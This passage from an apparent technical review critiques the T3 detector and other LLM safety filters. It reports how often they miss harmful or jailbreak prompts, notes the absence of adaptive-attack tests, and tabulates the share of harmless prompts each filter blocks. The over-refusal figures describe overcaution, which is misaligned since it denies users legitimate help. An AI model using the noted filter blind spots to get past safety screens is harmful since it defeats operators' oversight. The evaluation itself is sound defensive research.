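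OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless prompts that sound toxic and is meant to measure over-refusal. Because the test fixes over-refusal at 5%, the 22% is a miss rate. The 75% reduction in over-refusal that the paper reports is actually a reduction in missed toxic prompts compared with older out-of-distribution methods. The researchers also refitted T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show how a version fitted to general prompts would treat such prompts.

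### Where the safe test prompts come from

The safe test prompts in the main experiments come from the same collections as the ones T3 learned from. The tests therefore include no new kinds of legitimate use and don't measure the false positives that drift causes.

The choice of collections also puts the trained filters at a disadvantage. According to the paper's appendix, a quarter of the 40,000 safe prompts come from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that the researchers describe as containing extensive toxic content. When a trained filter flags any of this material, it counts as a false positive, whereas T3 has learned to accept it. If the safe test prompts have the same mix, a filter that flags a fifth of those from HH-RLHF reaches the 5% false-positive limit on those prompts alone.

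Operators also can't choose the false-positive rate of a filter that answers only yes or no. If such a filter flags more than 5% of safe prompts, the only setting that accepts 95% of them is to accept everything, which misses every harmful one. This probably explains why WildGuard and the plain version of Llama Guard missed all or nearly all harmful prompts on almost every set. When the researchers used Llama Guard's underlying probabilities instead, it missed between 49% and 83% on the six sets of toxic comments and posts.

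T3 did best on the two tweet collections, but it may have flagged those tweets because they were unlike the assistant instructions it learned from, not because they were offensive. The tests contain no harmless tweets, so they can't separate these explanations. The claim that T3 works across languages has the same problem. T3 flagged harmful prompts about equally well in 14 languages, but so would a filter that flags anything in an unfamiliar language. A test with harmless prompts in those languages could rule this out.

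T3 may also do worse in live traffic than on benchmarks, because two of its measures, recall and coverage, depend on which other prompts it is testing at the same time. A benchmark supplies up to 10,000 harmful prompts from one collection, so each one's nearest neighbours are mostly similar prompts, and its ball is small and contains few safe prompts. In live traffic, a rare harmful prompt would have mostly harmless neighbours, and its larger ball would be more likely to contain safe prompts. In a separate test on four sets, T3 missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful prompts with all four measures. It missed between 21% and 35% with only precision and density, which ignore the other prompts under test.

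The researchers also built T3 into vLLM, a popular program for running language models, where it checks batches of 32 texts while the model generates them. Generation took between 1.5% and 6% longer. They measured only speed in this setup, so it is unknown how well T3 detects harm in small mixed batches.

The choice of encoder also affects how much the filters miss. With larger encoders, T3 missed between 13% and 46% on the six sets of toxic comments and posts, compared with 2% to 21% in the main experiments. The one-class SVM's miss rate on OffensEval rose from 2% to about 40%. T3 still beat the older out-of-distribution methods by a wide margin, but an operator who changes encoders can't assume that the filter will work as before.

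### Is a harmful prompt unusual by definition?

The argument for T3 is that jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts are out of distribution by definition, because they have to depart from natural language to exploit the model. This is true of a gibberish suffix but not of a plainly worded request. For example, "How do I unlock a phone that isn't mine?" differs from an ordinary question by one word. In the perplexity results, some harmless instructions also scored higher than every harmful request in AdvBench.

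T3 fails a test of this kind in the paper. The test uses HH-RLHF, a dataset that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, often differing only in subtle phrasing. The researchers treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method they tried, including T3 and the trained filters, did noticeably better than chance. They blame the data, because the "safe" answers contain profanity, and conclude that methods like theirs work only when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions. They suggest using T3 to catch outliers and leaving cases near the boundary to a model that can reason about intent.

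In one experiment, however, T3 caught 44 of 46 prompts from the HILL jailbreak, which rewrites harmful requests as innocent questions from a learner. The researchers suggest that the hidden intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. But with only 46 prompts, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The safe prompts all came from one collection, Dolly, so a difference in style between Dolly and HILL could explain the result. Only 250 safe prompts were available for testing, so about a dozen determined the threshold.

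None of these experiments includes an adaptive attack, because every set of harmful prompts was fixed and written without knowledge of T3. The 2017 re-test of image detectors showed that such results can be a poor guide to how well a defence works against an attacker who knows it.

### Other screens from 2025 and 2026

Some newer filters detect unusual text more precisely than whole-prompt perplexity does. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token separately, comparing its probability under the language model with its probability under a uniform distribution. This is the ratio test against a reference distribution described in the section on legitimate data alone. Because adversarial tokens tend to appear next to each other, the method also gives less weight to one rare word in a normal sentence than to a run of rare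 words.

*Broken-Token* (2025) measures the number of characters per token, which requires no probabilities. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so encoded or scrambled prompts have a low ratio. Harmless text in languages that the tokenizer handles poorly probably has a low ratio too, and fluent harmful requests have a normal one.

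*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) encloses unsafe prompts as well as safe ones. It was trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all in ordinary language, and its out-of-distribution term treats both kinds as familiar and prompts transformed by jailbreak methods as unfamiliar. The two-class part of the filter handles plainly worded harm, so the enclosure only has to detect new kinds of attack, which the operator can then add to the training data. This division fits the evidence better than treating all harm as unusual. The test of how often the filter wrongly labels prompts unfamiliar used 954 ordinary prompts, but 640 of these were unsafe, so the result is a weaker guide to how often harmless users would be affected.

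A description of acceptable prompts can also reduce false positives when it works alongside a description of harmful ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a language model to grade each prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. The score is

score = ½ × (malicious grade) + ½ × (100 − benign grade)

The filter blocks prompts that score above 50. Each grade is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed one of the two grades.

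| Grades used | Attacks that passed the filter | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Malicious only | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Benign only | 48.5% | 0.2% |

With the malicious grade alone, the filter blocked almost a third of harmless prompts. With the benign grade alone, the setup closest to a one-class filter, it blocked hardly any harmless prompts but let nearly half of the attacks through. A different threshold might have given the benign grade a better balance between these two errors, so the comparison is stronger evidence for combining the grades than for the limits of either one.

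### Over-refusal in filters trained on harmful examples

Enclosure would be more attractive if filters trained on harmful examples refused many harmless prompts. Their measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test. XSTest, a standard test, contains harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Filter | Harmless prompts | Blocked |
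|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AlpacaEval, ordinary instructions | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard | OR-Bench | 2.2% |
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8% |
| PGuard, several versions | Average of XSTest and OR-Bench | 6.1% to 15.4% |
| NExT-Guard | Average of XSTest and OR-Bench | 17.4% |
| SIREN | Average of XSTest and OR-Bench | 22.4% |

The Llama Guard figures come from *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the Arbiter figure from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), and the rest from *PGuard* (2026). Filters that prompt a general language model without specially training it can also over-refuse. In *SoK*, a filter of this kind, SelfDefend, blocked 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts.

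A filter can have a low rate in this table and still be poor. Llama Guard blocked few harmless prompts, but in the *SoK* tests it let through 70% of jailbreaks on average when it screened prompts. *HE-Guardrail* draws the same conclusion about two other filters, which blocked at most 0.2% of harmless prompts on either test because their rules were more permissive.

In tests of prompt filters, the choice of harmless prompts can matter more than the choice of filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tests filters on the same harmful prompts but two sets of harmless ones, the first ordinary and the second deliberately difficult. For one text filter, the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless prompts it blocked fell from 87 percentage points to 22, so its false-positive rate must have risen by 65 points. For another filter, the gap fell only from 80 points to 71.

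Figures from real use are scarcer but more relevant to an operator. On real harmless traffic, the versions of *PGuard* blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of text prompts on average. This is close to the 5% that the T3 tests allow, and two versions of Qwen3Guard, another recent filter, blocked more. On traffic that included images, the same filters blocked at most 0.6% of prompts.
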